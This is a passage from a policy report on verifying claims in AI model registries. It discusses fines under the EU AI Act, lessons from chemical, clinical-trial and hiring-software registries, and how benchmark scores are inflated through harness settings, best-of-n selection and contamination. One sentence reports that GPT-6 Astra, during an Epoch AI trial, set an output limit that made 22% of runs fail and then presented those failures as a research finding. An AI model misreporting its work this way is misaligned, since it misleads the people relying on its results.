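Article 99(5) sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover for companies that supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to national authorities or notified bodies, but only when the information is given "in reply to a request". Companies fill in the database form because the law requires it, without receiving a request.

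Article 99(4) of the EU AI Act sets higher fines, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, for companies that breach certain duties, including the duty in Article 16 to register high-risk systems. Neither article mentions false entries. But the form in Annex VIII, as the European Commission publishes it, requires companies to provide the listed information and keep it up to date. A company that invents the information has arguably breached this requirement and could face the higher fine. This is an inference from the text, and courts will not have settled it yet, because Article 16 does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

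| Where the false statement appears | Rule | Maximum fine for a large company (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry for a high-risk system | Article 99(4), by inference | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Database entry for a system the company considers not high-risk | Not on the list in Article 99(4) | Left to national law, with the exceptions below |
| Reply to a request from a national authority | Article 99(5) | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
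| Information about a general-purpose model given to the Commission | Article 101 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

An official who doubts an entry can therefore simply ask the company in writing to confirm it. If the entry is false and the company confirms it, the company commits the offence that Article 99(5) explicitly describes.

The gap for systems that companies consider not high-risk is a problem because a company that wants to avoid the rules has most to gain by classifying its product that way. The European Commission's *Article 80* partly closes the gap. If an authority establishes that a company misclassified a system to get around the requirements, the company faces fines under Article 99. The authority has to show that this was the company's purpose, though it can also fine a company that fails to correct a misclassification in time. Officials may use the database to decide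 which systems to check, so a bland, false description could also make a check less likely.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, adds another exception. It puts the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, in charge of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model. For these systems, any breach of the Act can bring the higher fine, even if Article 99(4) doesn't list it. The AI Office can also enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give it access to a system, which should raise the detection rate. If M's developer sold its own tool for ranking job applicants, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a tool that a separate recruitment firm built on M.

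M itself falls under the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for developers that intentionally or negligently supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This wording is in the same clause as the duty to answer the Commission's requests, so it may cover only false replies. But the Commission can also fine a developer for breaching the Act's other rules on these models, including the duty to keep documentation.

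The maximum fine depends on the size of the company. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million, and the 2.5% chance from the earlier calculation gives an expected penalty of €7.5 million. Small and medium-sized companies face whichever limit is lower. A recruitment firm with €5 million in turnover could pay at most €150,000 under Article 99(4), so its expected penalty would be €3,750. Actual fines may be well below these limits, since authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional, how serious it was, and whether the company reported it. A company that discovers its own mistake therefore has some reason to report it.

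### Market bans and consumer law

McKernon and colleagues propose a ban on unregistered models that puts the duty on business customers, who would be fined for breaking it. They compare this with banks' duty to verify customers' identities and employers' duty to verify that new staff may work in the country. Each registered model would get a unique identifier and a certificate that buyers could look up, so the government would need fewer inspectors.

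This is a good way to make developers register, but it does very little to make them tell the truth, because the buyer checks only that an entry exists. M's developer gets its certificate whether M scored 73% or 63%. McKernon and colleagues liken the certificate to the padlock that web browsers show for secure sites, but a fraudulent shop can have a padlock too. A government seal could make false entries more damaging if buyers take it for approval of the contents. To enforce truth in this way, the agency would have to find that an entry was false and then withdraw the model's registration.

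The US has no federal registry of AI models, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, which could cover a false score on a public model card. Under its long-standing policy, the FTC considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

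The FTC is now using this power to investigate AI developers. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is not evidence that either company made a false claim.

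A subpoena lets officials compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which readers of a registry cannot do. But such investigations cover only a few prominent companies, after something has gone wrong, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on deceptive practices. The ban is also poorly suited to a confidential registry, because consumers never see the claims in it. Lying to a federal agency is a crime under a separate law, and some state laws, such as California's, also cover false statements about serious risks.

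### Exposure and reputation

Whether rivals, users and staff expose a false entry depends mostly on what they can see. In the Llama 4 Maverick episode, outsiders noticed the mismatch between the leaderboard and the released weights within days because both were public. If M's entry is confidential, a rival does not know which figure to test.

Even an easy test can expose a false entry only if somebody runs it. Any customer could have paid for the tests that Gao and colleagues ran on commercial Llama services, but it was researchers who ran them. Rivals are no more dependable than customers, because they may misreport results in the same way. A developer that reports the best of several attempts at a benchmark has little reason to complain when a competitor does the same.

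University researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the exhaust of its cars on ordinary roads, but by then the company had been selling the cars in the US for about five years.

Employees are in the best position to expose a false claim about training data or a missing test, since both leave few traces outside the company. But employees who speak up risk their jobs, may have signed confidentiality agreements, and may own shares that would fall in value. Some state laws on frontier AI protect employees who report certain dangers, but a wrong benchmark score would not usually count as one.

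People who want to complain also need a working way to do it. Enforcement of Local Law 144 relies mainly on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring software never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but with so many calls failing to reach it, it would have seen little evidence either way.

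A false entry damages a developer's reputation only after it is exposed, and that damage matters more to some developers than to others. A large developer with hospital contracts has a lot to lose. An anonymous account that uploads a model to a hub can start again under another name, and a start-up that is about to run out of money may care more about winning its next contract than about its long-term reputation. An exposed developer can also say that it made a mistake, and outsiders often cannot prove otherwise. An honest competitor that reports 63% may lose customers to M long before anyone discovers that M's real score is also 63%.

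### Chemical registrations in the EU

Older registries show how well self-reporting works. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, the rule since 2010 has been "no data, no market": companies must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before they can sell it. They assemble the safety data themselves.

ECHA had to check at least 5% of the registrations in each tonnage band. By the end of 2013 it had concluded 1,130 checks of registrations above 100 tonnes a year and found 69% of them non-compliant, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. That figure probably overstates non-compliance across the registry, because ECHA chose some dossiers at random but others over existing concerns. About 70% of the checks covered only part of a dossier.

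Two German agencies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), reviewed far more dossiers. According to the BfR, they started with 1,814 for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, then added 2,053 for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Reviewers compared each dossier's information on selected health and environmental effects with what REACH required. The table averages the results across those effects, using interim results from BfR (2018) and later ones from Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020).

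| Substances | Results from | Compliant | Non-compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 tonnes a year | 2018 | 31% | 32% | about 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 2018 | 44% | 19% | about 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 2020 | 45% | 24% | 31% |

Even with the dossiers in front of them, specialists could not reach a conclusion in about a third of cases. In the 2020 results, the share of data that was compliant ranged from 14% to 57%, depending on the effect in question.

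The German figures for "non-compliant" dossiers mainly measure how many were incomplete or weakly supported, and the rate of outright lies could be far lower. Companies may skip a standard test if they justify it, for instance with data on a similar substance. The BfR found that they took such options in about 70% of cases on average, and the justification was often inadequate.

The EU responded by raising the minimum share of dossiers checked from 5% to 20%. The European Commission (2019) proposed the change, the member states agreed unanimously, and it became law in 2020. With the other numbers in the deterrence calculation unchanged, this would raise the expected penalty from €250,000 to €1 million. But ECHA's latest report on REACH still lists data quality and late updates among the main difficulties, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation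 under REACH and CLP* (2026).

REACH resembles an AI registry in the ways that matter most for incentives. The company writes the entry, needs it in order to sell, and knows that officials will examine only a minority of entries. Companies can also use data on similar substances, much as an AI developer may rely on tests of an earlier version instead of testing the new one. But an AI registry would probably do worse than REACH in two respects. A model, unlike a chemical, may change every month after registration, and many AI risks lack the kind of standard tests that laboratories have for chemicals. An AI registry's one advantage is that repeating a benchmark takes hours, whereas a long-term toxicity study can take years.

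### Clinical trials in the US

ClinicalTrials.gov is a public US database in which companies and universities register medical trials and report their results. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to submit results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors who don't comply can be fined up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, used the registry's dates to work out when each trial's results were due. Of 4,209 trials, 41% reported on time and 64% had reported by the time of the study. Fines had little chance to deter anyone, because the Food and Drug Administration did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until April 2021, more than thirteen years after the law passed.

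*Reporting Discrepancies Between the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database and Peer-Reviewed Publications* (Hartung et al., 2014) compared registry entries with the matching journal articles for 110 trials, drawn from a random sample of later-stage trials with results in the registry. In 20% of the trials, the two sources gave different values for the main outcome, and in 15% they described that outcome differently. The number of patients with serious adverse events differed in 38 trials, and in 33 of those the number was higher in the registry.

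A mismatch does not show which source is wrong. But the results on adverse events are mildly encouraging for registries, because they suggest that a compulsory field with a precise question can get researchers to report bad news that they leave out of their articles. An AI registry could benefit in the same way by asking for specific results instead of a summary. Its staff could also compare each entry with the developer's papers and model cards, which would take little effort.

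The analogy is weaker for missing results. Sponsors generally register a trial around the time it starts, so anyone can see later that the results are overdue. A developer can test M on ten benchmarks in a week without telling anybody, then report the best three. An AI registry would get the same benefit only if developers declared their tests before running them. Trials also involve hospitals, ethics committees and patient records that inspectors can examine, while the only record of a benchmark run may be a log on the developer's computers.

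### Hiring software in New York

Local Law 144 is the closest of these cases to AI registries, because the claims are about AI systems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. They knew of no central repository run by the city. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results.

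Publication did not make the audits reliable. The city's enforcement department reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, DLA Piper reports. Some concerned the auditors' independence or the data and methods they used. The violations are unproven, and several may belong to one company. The 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, Timko and Schmidt explain, so they were not a random sample. They are presumably among the more conscientious employers, and the rest may well be worse.

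The two reviews provide a rare measurement of the detection rate used in the deterrence calculation. If all 17 findings were correct, the city's reviewers had caught about 6% of the problems in the material they reviewed. They had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so their poor result is better evidence of how much effort they made than of how hard the problems were to see. The department has since agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

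New York's law differs from a model registry in that employers, not developers, publish the claims, on their own websites. A central database would have preserved the old audits and made the missing ones easier to spot. New York employers could also quietly decide that the law did not apply to them. The EU's database narrows that loophole because companies must register even the Annex III systems they consider not high-risk.

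New York City also keeps a list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and the public servants who write the entries have no product to sell. The city still had no complete inventory when the Comptroller's office followed up on an earlier audit this year, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The list included a record number of tools in March, but the city relies on each agency to report what it uses.

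## Claims about performance

Rerunning the test is not enough to verify the statement that Model M "scores 73% on a 500-question benchmark". Of the three statements about M, this one looks the easiest to check, since anyone with the model and the questions can run the test again. But a rerun may give 66% for an honest entry if the tester uses different settings. It may also give 73% for a misleading entry if the developer trained M on the questions or picked M from ten models because it happened to score highest.

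### What a recorded score leaves out

A registry entry usually has one number per benchmark. At least six choices lie behind that number:

- the version of the model, including any compression of its weights
- the prompt, such as whether it contains worked examples
- the tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code
- the number of attempts at each question, and how the tester picks one answer from them
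- the computing budget, which for many recent models means how long they may reason before answering
- the scoring rule, including what happens to blank or badly formatted answers

The number of attempts alone can change a score substantially. M missed 135 of the 500 questions, for a score of 73%. If it has a 20% chance of answering each of those correctly on a new try, four more tries would yield a correct answer to about 59% of them (1 − 0.8^4), or 80 questions. A developer that counts a question as solved when any of five attempts succeeds could then report 445 out of 500, or 89%, for the same model.

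Several of these choices are built into the harness, also called a scaffold, the software that runs a model through a benchmark. It passes the tasks to the model, gives it tools and controls what information carries over from one step to the next. Two testers with the same weights and questions can get very different scores if their harnesses differ.

### o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute of this kind was over the score of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created. When OpenAI unveiled o3 in December 2024, it said that the model could answer 25% of them, according to Gülen (2025). Epoch AI tested the released model itself and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. Newer models have long since passed both scores.

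Epoch AI offered several innocent explanations, quoted in a BusinessGhana news story. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power per question. It might also have used a different set of problems, since the benchmark's November 2024 edition had 180 and the edition Epoch AI used had 290. The public version of o3 was also a different model, tuned for chat and product use, according to ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release.

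Gülen writes that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's 10%, and that its chief research officer had said the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". But nobody outside the company knew what those settings were. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, wrote that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two very different scores, and that Epoch AI did not know what the higher ones meant.

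So the 25% was probably accurate for a model and set-up that the public never got. A registry entry that gave it as "o3's score" would have led customers to expect a score about 15 points too high, and no outsider could have shown that the entry was false.

Epoch AI also had ties to OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and could see them and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI held back, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The agreement left Epoch AI free to test any model and publish the results. Epoch AI did publish an unflattering result, which is some evidence that this freedom was real.

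### Twelve scores for GPT-6 Astra

Such a disagreement can go much better when the tester publishes its settings, as a 2026 comparison shows. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on it, but the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Both scores came from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and published them on launch day.

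ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores on unpublished games, one score for each combination of harness and reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much the model thinks).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
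| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model must select which notes to carry forward as it plays. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It retains the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises conversations that have grown too long, which is called compaction.

The two headline figures come from different reasoning effort settings as well as different harnesses: 62.7% was measured at "max" and 99.9% at "high". At the same effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". More effort does not always improve the score. With the standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

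Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that a generic harness understates what its models can do. Two of its staff looked into the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, forcing the model to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

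OpenAI recommends testing with the settings that its products use. ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should manage with it. Both positions seem fair. A business that will use the model through OpenAI's products should care more about the results with OpenAI's settings, while an official who is ranking models from several companies needs the results from the shared interface. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them, and a registry could do the same.

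Even then, a reader could misunderstand the numbers. The scoring rule compares the number of moves the model needs with a human baseline, so 62.7% is not the share of games that the model solved. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

### The best of ten variants

A developer can also raise a score without changing any setting, by testing several models and reporting the best result. Suppose M's developer has trained ten variants of M that are equally good. Each would answer 70% of questions correctly on an endless supply of questions like those in the benchmark. A test with only 500 questions measures this with some error. The standard error, the typical size of that error, is

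√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 points. Some variants will happen to suit these 500 questions and score 72% or 73%, while others will score 67% or 68%. The best of ten results lies, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. So the developer can expect its best variant to show about 73%, although every variant is really at 70%.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected best score |
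|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% |
| 10 | 73.2% |
| 50 | 74.6% |

These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent. In practice, variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together and picking the highest score benefits less from chance. If three-quarters of the variance in their scores is common to all of them, the best of ten scores only about 71.6%.

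An official who repeats the test may not notice that the score is inflated. The lucky variant suits these particular questions, so it will score about 73% on them again, unless much of the luck came from randomness in its answers. To see the score fall back to about 70%, the official would need new questions, and a lot of them. With 500, the standard error is still 2 points, too large to tell 70% from 73% reliably. The official would need roughly 1,800 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

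A developer may do all this in good faith, since most developers finish training with several variants and have to choose one. They can avoid the problem with little effort by choosing the variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. A registry could also ask how many variants the developer tested, although checking the answer would require the developer's own logs.

### Private testing on LMArena

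*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) looks for this selection effect on LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena), the leaderboard from the Llama 4 Maverick episode. It uses data on about 2 million head-to-head comparisons, or battles, and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that LMArena let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they released. In March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten between January and March, and no university laboratory had any.

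LMArena's ratings use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into a score for each competitor. On LMArena's scale, an AI model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their battles, and one rated 17 points above should win about 52%.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, without telling LMArena, to measure how much luck there was to exploit. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different late candidates for a larger model. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

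They also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in a summary, while it is about 50 points for twenty in the main text.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says the rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and larger companies submit more because they build more. Cohere, which employs many of the paper's authors, had itself tested nine unreleased models that year with LMArena's help. The paper discloses Cohere's leaderboard entries and says the study included Cohere's private variants.

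LMArena calculates that picking the best of 50 identical models adds only about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes, and notes that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, adds that the simulation confuses gains from luck with gains from real differences in quality. If a developer's variants differ in quality, testing helps it find the best one, which is part of a benchmark's job. Only the gain from luck is a bias, and it shrinks as new votes come in.

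The note is right about that distinction, and 100 points is too much to attribute to luck. But 11 points may underestimate the effect of luck for a new model with fewer votes. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. At that level of error, the best-scoring of 27 identical models would gain about 21 points on average from luck alone. That gain is larger than the gap between the two copies, which was enough to place four models between them.

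The defence that new votes remove the luck also applies only to a live leaderboard. If M's developer copies a launch-day rating into a registry, new votes won't change the copy. For developers that test more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's rating as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. A registry that copies ratings should copy that mark too.

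In its early replies, LMArena mostly avoided the question of unpublished scores. This disappointed Willison, because letting developers withdraw bad results encourages them to game the system and hides how good their other models are. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. LMArena's stated policy is still to publish results only for models the public can use.

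Private testing also gives developers data. A company that connects its model through its own API receives every prompt that visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about 20% of the leaderboard's data, while 41 fully open models had received 9% between them. In one experiment, they trained a model once without leaderboard data and once with a mixture that was 70% leaderboard data. The model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, was 23.5% without the data and 49.9% with the mixture. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI instead of human voters, so the gain on the real leaderboard might be different. The result is still good evidence that training on one kind of question raises scores on that kind.

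### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmarks, discuss them and publish solutions.

Suppose 100 of the 500 test questions were in M's training data, and M answers all 100 correctly from memory. If M gets 365 questions right in total, it got only 265 of the other 400 right, or 66%. Its entry records 73%, and anyone who reruns the test will get 73%, but M will answer about 66% of new questions of the same kind correctly.

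A developer can check for contamination by searching for long runs of words that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. The method takes little compute, but it misses questions that someone has translated or reworded, and it wrongly flags questions that merely quote a well-known text. Outsiders can't use it without the training data. They usually can't rely on the developer's results either, since none of the 13 companies in the Stanford-led transparency index adequately disclosed this overlap.

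Outsiders can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the scores of the most capable models hardly dropped. Matching the difficulty is the hard part, because a drop could also mean that the new questions are harder.

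A third method compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. Competitions suit this method because they produce new questions every year. The MathArena project compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and in 2025 reported strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition. Here too, one year's questions may be harder than another's, although human contestants' results give some idea of the difference. The method also depends on the developer reporting the cutoff date honestly, and it doesn't work for later models that have trained on the newer questions.

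In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create, because of contamination. The benchmark has 500 tasks from real open-source software projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a bug and must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Companies had routinely reported scores on it since 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two faults had made the scores meaningless for the best models.

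OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out. OpenAI chose these tasks for their difficulty, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be flawed.

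The second fault was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI investigated by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies, for up to 15 turns per task, to try to get them to reproduce the official solution. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number.

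Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 may have been solved by skilful guessing, but contamination on this scale could account for all of the field's apparent progress in that time.

In OpenAI's probing, GPT-5 had the official solutions and could have leaked hints to the models it was testing. OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. It then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

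Faulty benchmarks are common. In October 2026, Epoch AI published reviews that rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, but it lacked the information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A registry that accepts any benchmark the developer names will therefore collect many scores that are accurate but come from faulty benchmarks.

### High scores and useful work

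Even a clean score on a sound benchmark may be a poor guide for choosing a model. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that chose by the overall number would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering. The index also changes as new results arrive. By late October, Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166, so an entry that gives an index score needs a date.

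Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people graded each result against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues consider this a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

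The November edition compared the next versions. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on the index, so a registry that recorded only index scores would not show this difference.

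The gap is large, but the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, so a few tasks that happen to suit one model could move the average a lot. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order using 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it weak at software engineering.

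The scoring standard affects how high the scores are as much as it affects how the models rank. The Remote Labor Index counts a freelance project only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same family. Both that figure and the 65% are fair measurements of "real work", but only the 65% includes credit for partly finished work.

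A registry could not record how useful a model is to every reader, but it could ask developers to name the kind of work each benchmark covers and warn buyers to try a model on a sample of their own work first.

### Ways to make scores checkable

A benchmark's owner can prevent most contamination by keeping some or all of the questions secret. Epoch AI did this with the part of FrontierMath that OpenAI could not see, and ARC Prize does it with the games it uses for official scores. But if the model's weights are private, the tester has to send the questions to the developer's computers. The developer then has the questions, though not the answers, and could train the next model on them unless a contract forbids it. Testers can replace the questions regularly, or run the evaluation inside secure hardware that hides the questions from the developer.

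Independent organisations also rerun benchmarks under their own settings. Epoch AI does this for its benchmarking hub, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and the services that sell them, runs new models through a common set of evaluations. In these reruns, the developer can't choose the prompt or the number of attempts, and the scores are comparable. Reruns do little about contamination when the questions are public.

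Reruns can also be expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, and about $359,000 in total. A multiple-choice test like M's costs far less, but benchmarks increasingly consist of long tasks that involve tools. A registry with 2,000 entries could not afford many checks at $17,000 or more each.

Results would be easier to check if they all came in the same format, with a field for each of the six settings. Motger and colleagues advise anyone selecting models from a hub to assess whether others could verify the reported performance, but free text in a model card makes this slow. Software could sort and compare structured records, and flag every score that lacks a prompt or a number of attempts. McKernon and colleagues want developers to submit question-by-question answers, which would let an official recalculate the score and notice if 50 blank answers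 had been counted as correct.

Hugging Face has such a format, which lets a developer store each result in a small structured file beside the model, with the benchmark, score, date and source. Other users can propose results too. The site marks a result as verified if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard open-source tool. For M, the mark would be good evidence that these weights got 365 questions right under known settings. It would not show whether M had seen the questions before or how many other variants the developer had tried.

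### How much an outsider can establish

An outsider can check a performance claim more thoroughly than most other claims in a registry. If M's weights and the benchmark are both public, a competent programmer needs only the settings from the developer to confirm or refute the 73%. If M is available only as a service, the programmer can still run the questions but cannot be sure that the service uses the version in the entry. In both cases, the programmer cannot find out how many variants the developer discarded or what the training data contained. Testing M on fresh questions shows the combined effect of these two factors on the score, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

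A performance score can be checked only while the model is available. Someone who saves a model's weights, the test harness and the questions can repeat the test in ten years. When a company retires a private model, its scores become impossible to check, and the version of o3 that scored 25% on FrontierMath was never open to public testing. Old questions also become less useful for testing new models as they leak into training data, so a registry should keep the results of checks made soon after release.

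The harm from a false score is usually modest. A buyer misled by three points probably loses little, and one who tries M on real work will soon notice a larger exaggeration. The harm is greater when nobody tests M on real work, or when mistakes are serious and hard to see, as in a hospital. It would also be greater if governments based legal duties on reported capability, as McKernon and colleagues hope. Developers near the threshold for those duties would then benefit from a score that was too low, and rivals and customers would have little reason to complain.

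## Claims about training data

Anyone who has Model M can test its benchmark score, but the statement that M "was trained only on licensed and public data" is about past events. The evidence is files, contracts and logs that the developer holds, plus any traces the data left in the weights. Companies have also scored poorly on data disclosure in every edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* since 2023.

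### Five parts of a data claim

A fuller statement about M might be that its developer trained it on 8 trillion tokens from a web archive and two newspaper publishers, held licences that permit commercial use, filtered out malicious code, and used no user conversations or pirated books. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Part | M's claim | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 8 trillion tokens | Training logs, or records of computing time |
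| Sources | A web archive and two newspaper publishers | The data files, crawler logs and invoices |
| Legal terms | The licences permit commercial use | Contracts, and the source websites' terms on the day of copying |
| Filtering | No malicious code | The filtering software, and the data before and after it ran |
| Absence | No user conversations or pirated books | All of the training data, with evidence that it really is all of it |

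The amount is the easiest part to check, because training a standard language model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. If M has 70 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens would take

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 operations

An auditor can estimate the computing time needed to train the model on the claimed number of tokens and compare it with the time the developer paid for. If the developer paid for only half that time, the claim is probably false. But the method counts a token each time it is used in training, so the auditor can't distinguish 4 trillion tokens used twice from 8 trillion used once.

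Claims that the training data excludes something are the hardest to check. One copy of a pirated novel in the data would refute M's claim, but confirming it requires the whole dataset and some reason to believe that the developer held nothing back. Random sampling helps very little. Suppose M's data has 5 billion documents, and an auditor reads 10,000 of them at random and finds no user conversations. The auditor can be 95% confident that conversations make up less than 0.03% of the data, but the data could still contain almost 1.5 million of them.

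Software can search all 5 billion documents for particular texts, such as every book in a known pirate library. It finds only texts the auditor knows to look for, and it can miss translated or reworded copies. The developer may also be wrong about its training data without knowing it. People post their chats with AI models online, where crawlers collect them, and a developer may train on text written by another model that was trained on conversations. A registry that asks about user conversations has to specify whether posted chats and this kind of model-written text count.

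### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

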